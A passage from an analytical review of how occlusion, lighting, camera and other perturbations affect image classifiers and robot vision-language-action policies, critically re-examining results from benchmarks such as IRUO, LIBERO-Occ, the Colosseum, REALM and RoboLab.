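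Occlusion makes objects harder for people to recognize too, so the networks' weaknesses don't account for all of the loss. On a smaller set without very blurred or small images, people's accuracy fell from 94.7% with no occlusion to 80.0% with more than half of the object hidden, while the best Swin set-up's fell from 94.0% to 77.2%.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that synthetic occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models. Their main evidence is a Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings of the same items agree more than expected by chance. Each of the six kinds of occlusion gave one ranking of the models, and the agreement was highly significant (p below 0.00000001 at both levels). But five of the six kinds were artificial, so similar rankings among those five could produce a significant result even if the real images gave a different order.

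A more direct check is to correlate the ranking of the set-ups under each artificial occluder with their ranking under real occlusion. The Spearman correlations below are calculated from the ranks that Kassaw and colleagues published for all 14 set-ups.

| Ranking compared with the real one | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no occlusion | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
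| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pasted objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zebra-patterned boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The artificial tests put the set-ups in roughly the right order. However, ordinary accuracy matched the real order better at the milder level, and only black boxes did slightly better than ordinary accuracy at the stronger level. The same problem of general quality also makes the results for road-scene filters hard to interpret. Realism did not help much here, since plain boxes matched the real order better than pasted objects did. Many of the 14 set-ups are variants of one another, though, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

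Solid boxes also lack the gaps found in a fence or a bush. When Kassaw and colleagues covered images with grids and thin lines, Swin performed much worse than people, although it had nearly matched them on images with large solid boxes. They suggest that tiny occluders corrupt many of the small patches into which such networks divide an image, while a large box covers some patches completely and leaves others clear. These grids were also artificial, so the result supports testing with real fences and leaves but does not measure failures behind them.

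### Vehicles behind pasted and real objects

An older comparison found larger changes in model rankings. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) tested vehicle classifiers on two datasets with the same classes and the same four levels of occlusion: 0%, 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% of the vehicle hidden. Occluded-Vehicles has pasted boxes and objects, and Occluded-COCO-Vehicles has real occlusion in ordinary photographs.

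The team designed its own classifiers, CompositionalNets, to handle occlusion. These networks keep the early layers of VGG-16 but replace the last ones with a model of where each part of a vehicle should appear. At each position in the image, the network uses whichever better explains the features, the vehicle model or a generic occluder model.

After training on unoccluded vehicles, the best CompositionalNet beat VGG-16 at every level of occlusion in both datasets. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden by pasted objects, CompositionalNet scored 88.4% and VGG-16 scored 62.2%. With real occluders instead, the scores were 79.5% and 60.3%. The test with pasted objects therefore overestimated accuracy under real occlusion by about nine points for CompositionalNet and about two for VGG-16.

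More closely matched models did not keep the same ranking when the occluders were real. Two versions of CompositionalNet used features from different layers of VGG-16, one earlier and one later. At the highest level of occlusion, the early-layer version led by 15 points behind pasted objects, 88.1% to 72.8%, but trailed behind real occluders, 76.7% to 78.1%. The

 second gap amounts to one photograph, because the real dataset has only 73 images at this level. The late-layer version had scored higher when the artificial occluders were white boxes, so the choice of artificial occluder decided which version appeared better.

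Pasted and real occlusion do have something in common, because training on pasted occlusion helped models handle real occlusion. When Kortylewski and colleagues added pasted occluders to the training photographs, VGG-16's accuracy at the highest level of real occlusion rose from 63.0% to 80.8%. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reports a similar gain for an object detector. Its average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 24.6% to 45.6% on the most heavily hidden vehicles.

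The choice of objects can matter more than whether the occluder is real. In the IRUO results, VGG-16 beat a CompositionalNet under every kind of occlusion, real or artificial, which reverses the result for vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the CompositionalNet design handles IRUO's more varied classes and scenes poorly. For a developer choosing a network to find half-hidden kitchen tools, testing on pictures of kitchen tools is probably more important than using realistic occluders.

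### Why the percentage hidden is not enough

All these datasets grade occlusion by the share of the object that is out of sight. Robot tests have adopted the same measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, added occluders to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and defined severity as

S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

where A_full is the area of the target in the image without the occluder and A_visible is the area that remains in view.

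Suppose a mug fills 10,000 pixels of the robot's image, and 1,500 of them belong to the handle. In one scene, a cereal box hides the whole handle and 2,500 pixels of the mug's body. In another, the box hides 4,000 pixels of the body and none of the handle. S, the hidden fraction of the mug's pixels, is 0.40 in both scenes, but the hidden share of the handle is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

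Suppose a policy lifts mugs by the handle and succeeds in 80% of attempts when the handle is visible and 20% when it is not. A test that covers the handle side and the opposite side equally often gives a success rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. In a crowded cupboard where neighbouring mugs hide the handle in 90% of attempts, the rate would be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. The test would overestimate success by 24 points even though it hides the same percentage of the mug. Hiding the handle might have little effect on a policy that grips the rim.

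The LIBERO-Occ results show a similar effect for whole objects. The five existing VLAs had success rates 30 to 43 percentage points higher when the occluder hid the receptacle, where the object should go, than when it hid the object they had to grasp. For π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, success was 67.9% with the receptacle hidden and 29.8% with the object hidden. This was despite the receptacle tasks having a slightly larger share of "heavy" occlusions, 30% compared with 26%. The two groups contain different tasks, which may account for part of the gap, but Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that grasping an object requires a more precise position than dropping it into a bowl.

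The severity labels cover different amounts of occlusion in different task groups, because the team called the least hidden quarter of each group "light" and the most hidden quarter "heavy". "Light" extends to about 60% hidden in the group that tests spatial layouts, but only to 37% in the group that tests different goals. A half-hidden object can therefore count as light in the first group and medium in the second.

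A more useful record would show what fraction of the part needed by the robot is hidden from each camera at several moments in the attempt. A simulator can supply all of this. On a real robot, someone has to label the images, but even a note of whether the handle was visible would help.

### Blocking a robot's camera

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) tested a more drastic kind of occlusion in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments for testing robots. They ran π0.5 on a simulated arm with a wrist camera and an external camera. Success fell to 2% when they occluded the wrist camera and to 20% when they occluded the external one.

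The paper does not explain how the team blocked each view. A black image, an object held against the lens and a partial cover could have different effects, especially on a policy trained without black images. Blocking a camera hides the arm and the whole workspace as well as the target, so the test is closer to a dirty lens or a failed camera than to a mug behind a box.

Kim and colleagues also did not check the occlusion result on hardware. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success in picking up objects, with real results from 752 attempts in RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests. The comparison had no blocked-camera condition, so it supports using the simulator to rank policies on ordinary picking tasks but cannot show whether a real robot with a covered wrist camera would succeed 2% of the time or 30%.

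The main results in LIBERO-Occ come from policies that received only the external camera view. Restoring the wrist camera view raised success by 2 to 8 points in the original tasks but by 22 to 46 points in the occluded ones. The large drops in the main results would therefore exaggerate the danger of occlusion for a robot with a working wrist camera.

Masking random pixels imitates real occlusion even less closely. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) tested π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, after further training on real demonstrations, and hid 30% of the pixels in one camera's image at a time. Success at precise placement fell from 40–50% to 20–30%. Because the hidden pixels are scattered, some of every part of the object stays visible, so the test measures tolerance of a damaged image more than the ability to deal with a hidden handle.

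### Physical occluders and real robots

Few robot studies test the same policies with matching simulated and physical occluders. Such paired trials matter because simulated occlusion can change which policy looks best. On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest success rate of the five existing VLAs, at 95.8%, and UniVLA had the lowest, at 88.3%. With occluders and no wrist view, UniVLA had the highest, at 57.1%, and OpenVLA-OFT fell to 48.0%. Unlike the IRUO test, this one gives developers information that the unperturbed scores do not. Without paired trials, however, nobody knows whether the same reversal would occur on a real arm. Until someone runs them, a simulated result can show that a policy relies on a certain view, but it is weak evidence of how often the robot will fail or whether occlusion is a bigger problem than dim light.

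The closest thing to a paired comparison is *CLARO* (2026), which tested systems that retrieve a named object from a pile, both in simulation and with 80 real attempts per method. Its results give some reason for caution, because OWG outperformed ThinkGrasp in simulation but did worse than it on the real robot. The real piles hid more of the target, sometimes all of it, and the real camera looked from the front at an angle, which made grasping harder. Either change could have caused the reversal, so it cannot be attributed to the difference between rendered and physical occluders.

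Physical occluders can also get in the robot's way. In *Mind-VLA* (2026), a real object blocked about 25% of the target. Average success fell from 67% to 54% for the paper's own policy and from 57% to 28% for a closely matched comparison policy. Any contact between the arm and the occluder counted as a failure, so the drops reflect both poor vision and poor obstacle avoidance. A box pasted into the camera image would test only vision. LIBERO-Occ partly controls for physical obstruction by replaying the original demonstration in each occluded scene and keeping only scenes where it still succeeds. An added object can also distract a policy without hiding anything, so *Distracted Robot* (2025) scores cluttered scenes where the target is occluded separately from those where it is not.

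Some failures depend on what the occluder looks like. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a real-world attempt in which a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard bottle that the robot was supposed to pick up. In the external camera's image, the system merged the two bottles into one object, an error that can send the gripper into the target instead of around it. The wrist camera's image still showed the mustard's correct position, but the policy had no way to favour that view. A black box hiding just as much of the mustard bottle would not give the system a second bottle to merge it with.

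A robot that moves its camera can also remember what it saw from an earlier position. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) tested this on a real arm with a wrist camera. With partial occlusion, the full system succeeded in three of five attempts, and a version without memory across views succeeded in none. If memory made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in six.

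## The Colosseum benchmark in simulation and on a real arm

Paired trials are rare for occlusion, but some have been available for colour, lighting and camera position since 2024. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kinds of change in a simulator and around a laboratory robot arm. The simulated benchmark covers 20 tasks, 14 perturbation factors and five policies. The real-world test is much smaller, with four tasks and one type of policy.

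### How the benchmark changes a scene

The tasks come from RLBench, an older collection of 100 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and range from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. Twelve of the factors change what the cameras see:

- the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles, such as a wine bottle;
- the colour, texture and size of the object that receives it, such as the wine rack;
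- the colour and texture of the table, and the texture of the walls;
- the colour of the light, the position of the cameras, and distractors (extra objects that play no part in the task).

The other two factors, friction and mass, change how objects move.

Three directional lights, which behave like distant lamps, surround each simulated scene. To change the light colour, the software draws random red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 and applies them to all three lights. A draw of (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) makes the light red, while (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) gives a very dim white light. Because this perturbation can change brightness as well as colour, a failure could come from either.

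In the laboratory, the team lit the table from one side with a single colour-changing spotlight, and the camera's automatic white balance may have removed some of the colour. Pumacay and colleagues do not report matching the spotlight's colour or brightness to the simulated lights, so the real and simulated lighting changes may differ in severity.

### Results in simulation

Two of the policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, use 2D camera images and a vision network pretrained on real pictures or video. PerAct and RVT also use depth readings to build a 3D representation of the scene. The team trained these four policies on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. The fifth, VoxPoser, received no training on the tasks and uses a language model to write code that guides the arm. Each policy attempted each task 25 times under every factor that applied to that task.

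Pumacay and colleagues report that single factors reduced the success rate by 30–50% relative to its nominal value, and that all factors together reduced it by at least 75%. They name distractors, object colour and lighting as the most damaging.

The table gives average success over all 20 tasks for the two strongest policies, calculated from the paper's task-by-task results.

| Condition | PerAct | Drop in points | RVT | Drop in points |
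|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 34.5% | | 43.6% | |
| Colour of handled object | 24.0% | 10.5 | 26.0% | 17.6 |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 7.4 | 18.8% | 24.8 |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 5.4 | 34.0% | 9.6 |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 11.3 | 45.2% | −1.6 |
| Camera position | 36.3% | −1.8 | 42.2% | 1.4 |

Changing the light reduced PerAct's success rate by 16% of its nominal value and RVT's by 22%, both well below the 30–50% range. PerAct's drop was 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way from chance in the test attempts alone. The ranking of factors also depends on the policy. Of the five factors listed, table texture harmed PerAct the most but did not harm RVT.

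The other three policies succeeded too rarely for their results to show much about robustness. Without perturbations, their success rates averaged 2.9% for R3M-MLP, 3.4% for MVP-MLP and 5.4% for VoxPoser. When the light changed, MVP-MLP fell from 3.4% to 1.6%, losing more than half its success rate but less than two percentage points. VoxPoser did slightly better with every perturbation (6.0%) than with none, so the 75% loss applies only to the other four policies.

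The benchmark's public leaderboard ranks policies by the percentage change in their success, so VoxPoser would beat RVT on the combined condition even though it fails at 18 of the 20 tasks without perturbations. RoboCasa-Shift avoids this problem by keeping only tasks that the policy could already do.

### Training with every perturbation switched on

Pumacay and colleagues also trained a PerAct model on 100 demonstrations per task in scenes with all the perturbations active. In such scenes, this model succeeded in 27.5% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The original model succeeded in 34.5% of attempts without perturbations, so training on perturbed scenes recovered about three quarters of the drop.

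The team takes the remaining 7-point gap as a sign that the perturbations make the tasks themselves harder. This is plausible, since a smaller object can be harder to grip and a distractor can get in the way. But the retrained model had the same number of demonstrations to cover far more varied scenes, and more data might have closed the gap. Either way, most of the original loss came from unfamiliar scenes.

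The retrained model's 27.5% is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar change, because its training included the same kinds of perturbation. The experiment also took place only in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model would do better on a real arm.

### The check on a real arm

For the real-world test, the team 3D-printed the objects for four of the tasks: putting a square onto a peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping up a cube with a spatula and placing a chess piece. They used a Franka Panda arm, the same model as in the simulator. Most factors had two real-world variants, such as red and blue versions of an object, two table mats or two new camera positions.

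The team trained one PerAct model on real demonstrations, five per task, and another in simulation on the same four tasks. Each model then completed three runs of 10 attempts in the nominal condition and under each factor. The next table shows how closely the simulated and real success rates agreed, measured by R squared.

| R squared | Factors |
|---|---|
| 0.74 to 0.94 | Light colour, table colour, wall texture, distractors, and the colour, texture and size of the receiving object |
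| 0.46 to 0.52 | Colour of the handled object, table texture, camera position |
| No figure in the text | Texture and size of the handled object |

The overall figure is 0.614. If this is a plain average over the 12 visual factors, the two without a stated figure must average well below 0.5. The check on the real arm probably didn't include friction and mass, since the first version of the paper, *The Colosseum* (2024), had only the 12 visual factors and reported the same seven strong correlations.

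On the real arm, changing the colour of the handled object cut success by 82.6% of its nominal value. Object colour was also among the most damaging factors in simulation, which gives some support to the benchmark's ranking of conditions. However, the simulation used 20 colours and the real tests only two, so the size of the real loss may depend heavily on those two colours. Changing the object's size raised success on the real arm by about 4%.

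### One design, two networks

The simulated and real scores come from two networks of the same design, one trained in simulation and the other on data from the real arm. Comparing the scores therefore cannot show that a network that fails under red light in the simulator will also fail under red light on a real table.

Pumacay and colleagues have a reasonable case that the comparison is fair. The printed objects match the simulated ones, and the two models' nominal success rates differed by only 6.67 points. The models also processed equal numbers of training examples, since one took 200,000 steps with one example each and the other 50,000 steps with four. Had the simulation-trained model been run on the real arm, it might have failed even without a perturbation, because real images and contact differ from simulated ones. Its failures under red light would then have been hard to interpret.

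Networks with similar nominal scores can still rely on different visual cues. With only five demonstrations per task, the real-trained model could easily have learned to find a block by its colour, while the simulation-trained one relied more on its shape. The check is most useful for choosing a network design. To find out whether a particular trained policy is safe to deploy, an engineer would need to run that same policy in both settings.

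The real-arm test also cannot show whether the benchmark ranks policies correctly, because PerAct was the only policy tested on the arm. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare policies. For example, *BridgeVLA* (2025) presents a policy that beat its competitors in 13 of the 14 conditions tested. That advantage may be real, but the 2024 hardware results provide no evidence either way.

### What the R squared values measure

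Pumacay and colleagues calculated R squared separately for each factor, using success rates on the different tasks as data points. Some tasks are harder than others in both simulation and reality, and this alone can produce a high R squared. In the 20-task experiment, PerAct's nominal success was 4% for the peg task, 24% for the block, 44% for chess and 76% for the spatula. If the same tasks are easy or hard for a real arm, its scores under red light will tend to correlate with the simulated ones, even if red light affects performance quite differently in simulation and reality.

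PerAct's simulated results show how strong this effect can be. Across the 20 tasks, nominal success explains 86% of the variation in success under changed light (R², calculated from the task-by-task scores). The nominal scores contain no information about the effect of light, yet they predict the perturbed scores about as well as the simulated scores predicted the real ones. Correlating the drops in success in simulation with those on the real arm would be a fairer test, because it removes each task's nominal difficulty, but the paper does not report that correlation.

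The number of data points is also unclear. According to the main text, each run of each task counts as one point, which gives 12 per factor, but the chart's caption mentions one run per task, which would give four. With four points, two unrelated sets of scores would exceed an R squared of 0.74 about one time in seven. This would be much less likely with 12 points, but three runs of the same task are not independent evidence about a factor's effect.

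Average success rates are a better measure of the size of a failure. For light colour, table colour, table texture, distractors and the texture of the handled object, the simulated and real averages differed by less than 5 percentage points. Table texture had only a moderate R squared, so the averages can match well even when the individual tasks match poorly. If each average covers 120 attempts (30 for each of four tasks), the difference between them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The result for light is encouraging, but the comparison could easily have missed a true gap of 10 points.

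### Three realistic tables

The main check varied one factor at a time, but a real room differs from the training scene in several ways at once. The team therefore set up a workbench, a dining table and a study table, and compared each with a laboratory scene that combined the corresponding perturbations. According to the paper's appendix, the team tested the PerAct model trained on real demonstrations in both kinds of scene. The comparison tests whether staged changes resemble a realistic scene and doesn't involve the simulator.

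For each version, the model did five trials, each with ten attempts to slide the block to its target. The averages and the last column below are calculated from the published trial scores.

| Changes in the scene | Staged version | Realistic version | Published R squared | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, object size | 24% | 12% | 0.75 | −0.87 |
| Distractors, light colour | 64% | 46% | 0.01 | −0.10 |
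| Light colour, table texture, distractors, object size | 36% | 20% | 0.83 | −0.91 |

Pumacay and colleagues describe the R squared values of 0.75 and 0.83 as strong correlations, but all three correlations are negative, which R squared doesn't show because squaring r removes its sign. In the scene with distractors and a changed object size, the staged version's worst trial (10%) is paired with the realistic version's best (30%). The trials are repeated runs of one condition, so there is little reason to expect the first staged trial to match the first realistic one. We can therefore learn little about the perturbations from either the high R squared values or the negative signs.

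The averages are more informative. The three combinations ranked in the same order in both versions, although this would happen by chance one time in six. For each combination, success was also 12 to 18 percentage points lower in the realistic scenes. Across 150 attempts per version, the success rate was 41% in the staged scenes and 26% in the realistic ones, a gap too large for chance variation between attempts alone to explain. The staged perturbations probably left out something that made the real tables difficult, or used milder versions of the same changes.

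### The 2026 hardware check

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark in a faster simulator, with 28 tasks and 19 factors. Its hardware check covered five tasks, each attempted 20 times in the nominal condition and 20 times under each of six perturbations. The policy on the real arm was an ACT model, a fairly small network trained from scratch on 60 real demonstrations per task.

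Across the 35 combinations of task and condition, R squared was 0.49. The fitted line was

simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1,

with both rates in percent. A real success rate of 30% corresponds to about 41% in simulation, and the line stays above the real rate all the way up to 100%. The simulator was therefore too optimistic on average. The 35 points also mix easy and hard tasks, so task difficulty could again account for part of the agreement.

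Morgan and colleagues put more weight on relative robustness, which is success under a perturbation divided by nominal success. On this measure, simulation and reality differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of nominal attempts both in simulation and on the real arm, and the simulator predicts 40% under new lighting, or 80% of the nominal rate. With an average error, the real success rate would be about 34% or 46%, a drop of 16 or 4 points instead of the predicted 10. That may be accurate enough to identify the worst factors, but it is too rough for setting a safety limit.

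The hardware check again used only one policy, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge, and its results may not generalize to pretrained ones. On the simulated single-arm tasks, visual perturbations lowered ACT's success rate by an average of 28.6 points and that of the VLA π0.5 by 7.7, although π0.5 also started from a lower success rate. Lighting changes harmed the general-purpose policy in RoboLab far less than they harmed PerAct and RVT.

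## REALM and RoboLab: tests of general-purpose policies

The Colosseum's hardware check compared two separately trained networks, so it could not show whether a given policy fails under the same conditions in simulation and on a real robot. Several newer benchmarks avoid this problem by training the policy on real robot data and using the simulator only for evaluation, so the same network runs in the simulator and on the real arm.

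*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs in this way, and *RoboLab* and *MolmoSpaces* did the same with their VLAs in 2026. All three papers rely on DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations from many real settings. DROID is also the name of the standard robot used to collect the data, a Franka arm with a gripper, an external camera and a wrist camera.

RoboLab argues that training and testing in the same simulator encourages policies to learn that simulator's quirks. Training on real data avoids this, but then even the unperturbed simulated scene is unfamiliar to the policy because it is rendered. A low score under red light may be due to the rendering, the light, or the combination. The test therefore works only if the policy does reasonably well in the unperturbed simulator.

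### Matching the simulated arm to the real one

Besides the problem of unfamiliar images, if the simulated arm moves differently from the real one, the gripper can miss a mug under any lighting. Such misses lower the nominal score and leave less room for perturbations to reduce it further.

Sedlacek and colleagues rewrote the simulator's arm controller to follow the real DROID controller. That left 14 unknown values: the friction in each of the arm's seven joints, and the inertia that each motor adds. To estimate them, the team replayed recorded real movements in the simulator and minimized the difference in joint angles:

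L = Σᵢ Σₜ ‖qᵢₜ(real) − qᵢₜ(sim)‖²

Here q is the list of seven joint angles, i is the index of the recorded movement, and t is the moment within that movement. The team made the first estimates with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries batches of values and generates new ones near the best, then refined them with a further search. They used only three movements because replaying them was slow. After the adjustment, the simulated arm followed the real path much more closely than it did with the simulator's default controller. But the fit covers only the arm's motion, not how a cup slides on a table or slips between the gripper's fingers.

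The team considered the rendered images realistic enough to use unaltered. As a check, they replayed the same robot movement in reality and in simulation and compared π0's attention maps, which show how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. Over about 280 video frames, the maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. Rendering alone therefore doesn't seem to radically change which parts of the image π0 relies on. However, the check covered only one movement in ordinary light, so it provides little evidence about whether this still holds under a coloured lamp.

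### Nearly 800 paired trials

For the paired trials, the team simulated a set-up in its own laboratory that the policies had not seen in training. The three VLAs were π0, GR00T N1.5 and π0-FAST, a π0 variant that encodes movements differently. They attempted seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations, producing nearly 800 pairs, each with one real and one simulated attempt. A behavioural perturbation requires the robot to move differently, for instance because the object is heavier or in a new place.

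Sedlacek and colleagues scored task progression, which gives partial credit for each stage, instead of counting successes. Putting an object into a container has five stages: reach, grasp, lift, move close and place inside. A robot that lifts the object and then drops it scores 0.6.

Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, both overall and under each perturbation (p < 0.001 in every case). The points also lay close to the line of equal scores, so simulated scores were not much higher or lower than real ones on average. In Colosseum V2, by contrast, simulated success was generally higher than real success. MMRV was also low, which means the simulator seldom misranked two policies whose real scores were far apart.

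This is better evidence than the Colosseum offers that a simulator can rank trained policies, because it compares the same networks in simulation and on real robots, and tests more than one. The three policies were probably easy to rank, though, because their performance differed so much. In REALM's larger simulated test, π0-FAST was clearly ahead and GR00T N1.5 clearly behind. Low p-values were also easy to reach. If each perturbation contributes 21 points, one for every VLA and task, any r above about 0.67 would give p below 0.001.

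Partial credit also makes a drop in average progression harder to interpret. Suppose a change in lighting causes 20 more attempts in every 100 to fail at the last of the five stages. Success falls by 20 points, but average progression falls by only 0.04. If the same 20 attempts failed at the first stage, progression would fall by 0.20. A simulator could therefore predict progression closely and still badly mispredict the success rate.

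### The order of the factors

The larger test took place only in simulation. Each VLA attempted ten tasks 25 times in the nominal condition and 25 times under each of 15 factors, for about 4,000 attempts per VLA. To measure a factor's effect, the team used the root mean squared deviation:

RMSD(p) = √[(1/MT) Σₘ Σₜ (rₘₜ(p) − rₘₜ(nominal))²]

M is the number of VLAs, T is the number of tasks, and rₘₜ is the average progression of VLA m on task t. The published ranking adjusts this measure for each VLA. The table gives the ranks of some of the factors, with 1 for the largest effect.

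| Rank of 15 | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot must handle an object it has not seen before |
| 2 | The object's position |
| 3 | Extra objects in the scene (distractors) |
| 4 | The instruction requires knowledge of the world |
| 6 | The object's size and shape |
| 8 | The external camera's position |
| 11 | The object's mass |
| 14 | The colour and intensity of the light |
| 15 | Blur and contrast |

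RMSD measures the size of a change but not its direction. If moving the camera raises the score by 0.2 on one task and lowers it by 0.2 on another, the average change is zero but the RMSD is 0.2. Moving the external camera did sometimes raise the scores of both π0 and π0-FAST. A factor with a high rank therefore changes results but doesn't always make them worse.

RMSD is above zero even when a factor has no effect, because two sets of 25 attempts rarely have exactly the same average. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, and the two sets are independent, chance would produce an RMSD of about 0.08 to 0.11. The four purely visual factors all had values of at least 0.12. The effect of light, near the bottom of the list, may therefore be barely larger than noise. The effect of object position is much clearer, because changing the position lowered the average progression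 of both π models by 0.12 across all ten tasks.

A comparison with RoboCasa-Shift shows that such a ranking depends on how strong each perturbation is. Both studies tested GR00T N1.5 among other policies, and both found that light had little effect. But blur had the least effect of the factors ranked in REALM, whereas the strongest blur in RoboCasa-Shift made GR00T N1.5 fail completely, most likely because RoboCasa-Shift blurred the images more. The paired trials with the real robot cover only five of REALM's 15 factors, so they can support at most part of REALM's ranking.

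### Lighting in RoboLab and MolmoSpaces

RoboLab's main benchmark has 120 tasks, but its perturbation tests use only two simple ones: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The paper's text reports 90–100% success under lighting changes for the models in general, but its detailed results support that range only for π0.5.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
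| Light colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Object position, 10 cm range | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Object position, 30 cm range | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera position and angle | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera position and angle | 60% | 25% | 10% |

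These are success rates rather than drops, because the paper gives no nominal rate for the two tasks. The omission hardly matters for π0.5 under shadows or overexposure, where it never failed, but without a nominal rate we can't tell whether π0's 25% with a new background is a loss. Still, π0 succeeded 70% of the time in dim light and 0% under shadows or overexposure, a difference too large to be chance even if each figure rests on only ten attempts. At least some of the lighting changes must have harmed π0 badly.

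π0-FAST's 70% in dim light is harder to interpret. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the light may have made no difference.

All three policies did worse when the wrist camera moved than when the external one did. To examine this further, the RoboLab team estimated which camera positions were most likely given that an attempt had succeeded:

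p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) · p(θ)

Here θ is the camera's displacement, p(θ) is the range of displacements the team tried, and a neural network estimates the left-hand side from the recorded attempts. Successes clustered near zero displacement for the wrist camera and spread more widely for the external one. If displacement made no difference, they would have spread over the same range as the attempts. REALM's camera factor moves only the external camera, so that factor's eighth place probably understates how much camera position matters for these policies. Mounting faults can cause such displacements on real robots.

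In MolmoSpaces, Kim and colleagues varied the light's intensity and found little effect on success, although the paper's introduction lists dependence on lighting conditions among the failure modes that the simulator revealed. The experimental result is a better guide than the introduction's general remark, but it concerns only intensity, and in RoboLab, π0 coped far better with dim light than with shadows or a change of colour.

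### Robust policies or easy light

Low sensitivity to rendered light could mean that the policies are robust, or that the renderer leaves out what makes real light difficult. The benchmark teams lean towards the first explanation. Sedlacek and colleagues credit the variety of visual conditions in DROID and the pretrained vision-language models inside the VLAs. Kim and colleagues think image augmentation during training is the likely cause.

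Variety in DROID cannot be the whole explanation, because all the policies in RoboLab had further training on DROID and π0 still failed completely under moving shadows. REALM and RoboLab both tested π0 and use the same underlying simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, but lighting was a minor factor in REALM and decisive for π0 in RoboLab. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different tasks and lighting changes, and REALM's ranking combines three VLAs. However, they show that "VLAs are robust to lighting" is too broad a conclusion.

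π0's failures also count against the idea that rendered light is easy for every policy. The Colosseum's coloured lamps lowered scores as well, though for older types of policy with much narrower training. A renderer can clearly produce lighting that some policies cannot handle.

The test may still be too easy for a stronger policy such as π0.5. A banana and a bowl are easy to tell apart, and neither has the moving highlights of a steel pan or a drinking glass. A test that draws light settings at random also averages results from harsh and mild conditions, so a policy could fail at the extremes and still score well.

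Changing one factor at a time can also miss a failure. In a dim room, a real camera may amplify its signal, which adds grain, or keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. A simulator that only dims its lights produces a dark but sharp image. On a real robot, dimmer light could therefore cause the kind of blur that stopped the policy in RoboCasa-Shift, and a test that varies lighting and blur separately would miss that failure.

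Real-robot tests from 2026 do not settle the question. Cowling's policies tolerated dim light, but probably because of automatic exposure, so a real robot's tolerance of dim light may be unrelated to diverse training data.

Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mask World Model*, changed the lighting, background and object colours around a real Franka arm. Their policy learns to predict the future positions of the robot and objects as labelled outlines, instead of predicting every future pixel. The reasoning is that a model that predicts pixels has to give as much weight to a change in lighting as to a movement of the gripper. The team reports that their policy was more robust to the real changes than policies built on ordinary video prediction, and that its success rate averaged 67.5% over four real tasks.

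That result suggests that appearance still causes trouble for some policies on real robots. It cannot show whether rendered lighting is too easy a test, because the policies and tasks differ from those in RoboLab, and the paper's main simulated scores (98.3% on LIBERO and 68.3% on RLBench) come from the standard versions of those benchmarks. Answering that question would require testing one policy in simulation and on a real robot, with the same lamps in both, and recording the camera's exposure.

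The evidence so far shows only that π0.5 probably tolerates moderate changes in light when it moves simple objects. That evidence comes mainly from simulation, since neither RoboLab nor MolmoSpaces checked its lighting result on a real arm.

### What agreement between scores leaves open

Sedlacek and colleagues correlated scores rather than drops in score, so differences in task difficulty can inflate the agreement, as they can in the Colosseum. In this invented example, one policy attempts three tasks in normal light and under a coloured lamp.

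| Task | Real, normal | Real, coloured | Real drop | Simulated, normal | Simulated, coloured | Simulated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The correlation r is 0.99 across the six pairs of scores but −1 across the three pairs of drops. The simulation correctly predicts which task is hard, but it reverses the order of the tasks by how much the lamp lowers their scores. An engineer who relied on it to choose which task to protect from coloured light would choose the wrong one.

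The problem remains when we look at each perturbation separately, as REALM does. Under the coloured lamp alone, the simulated and real scores again agree almost perfectly.

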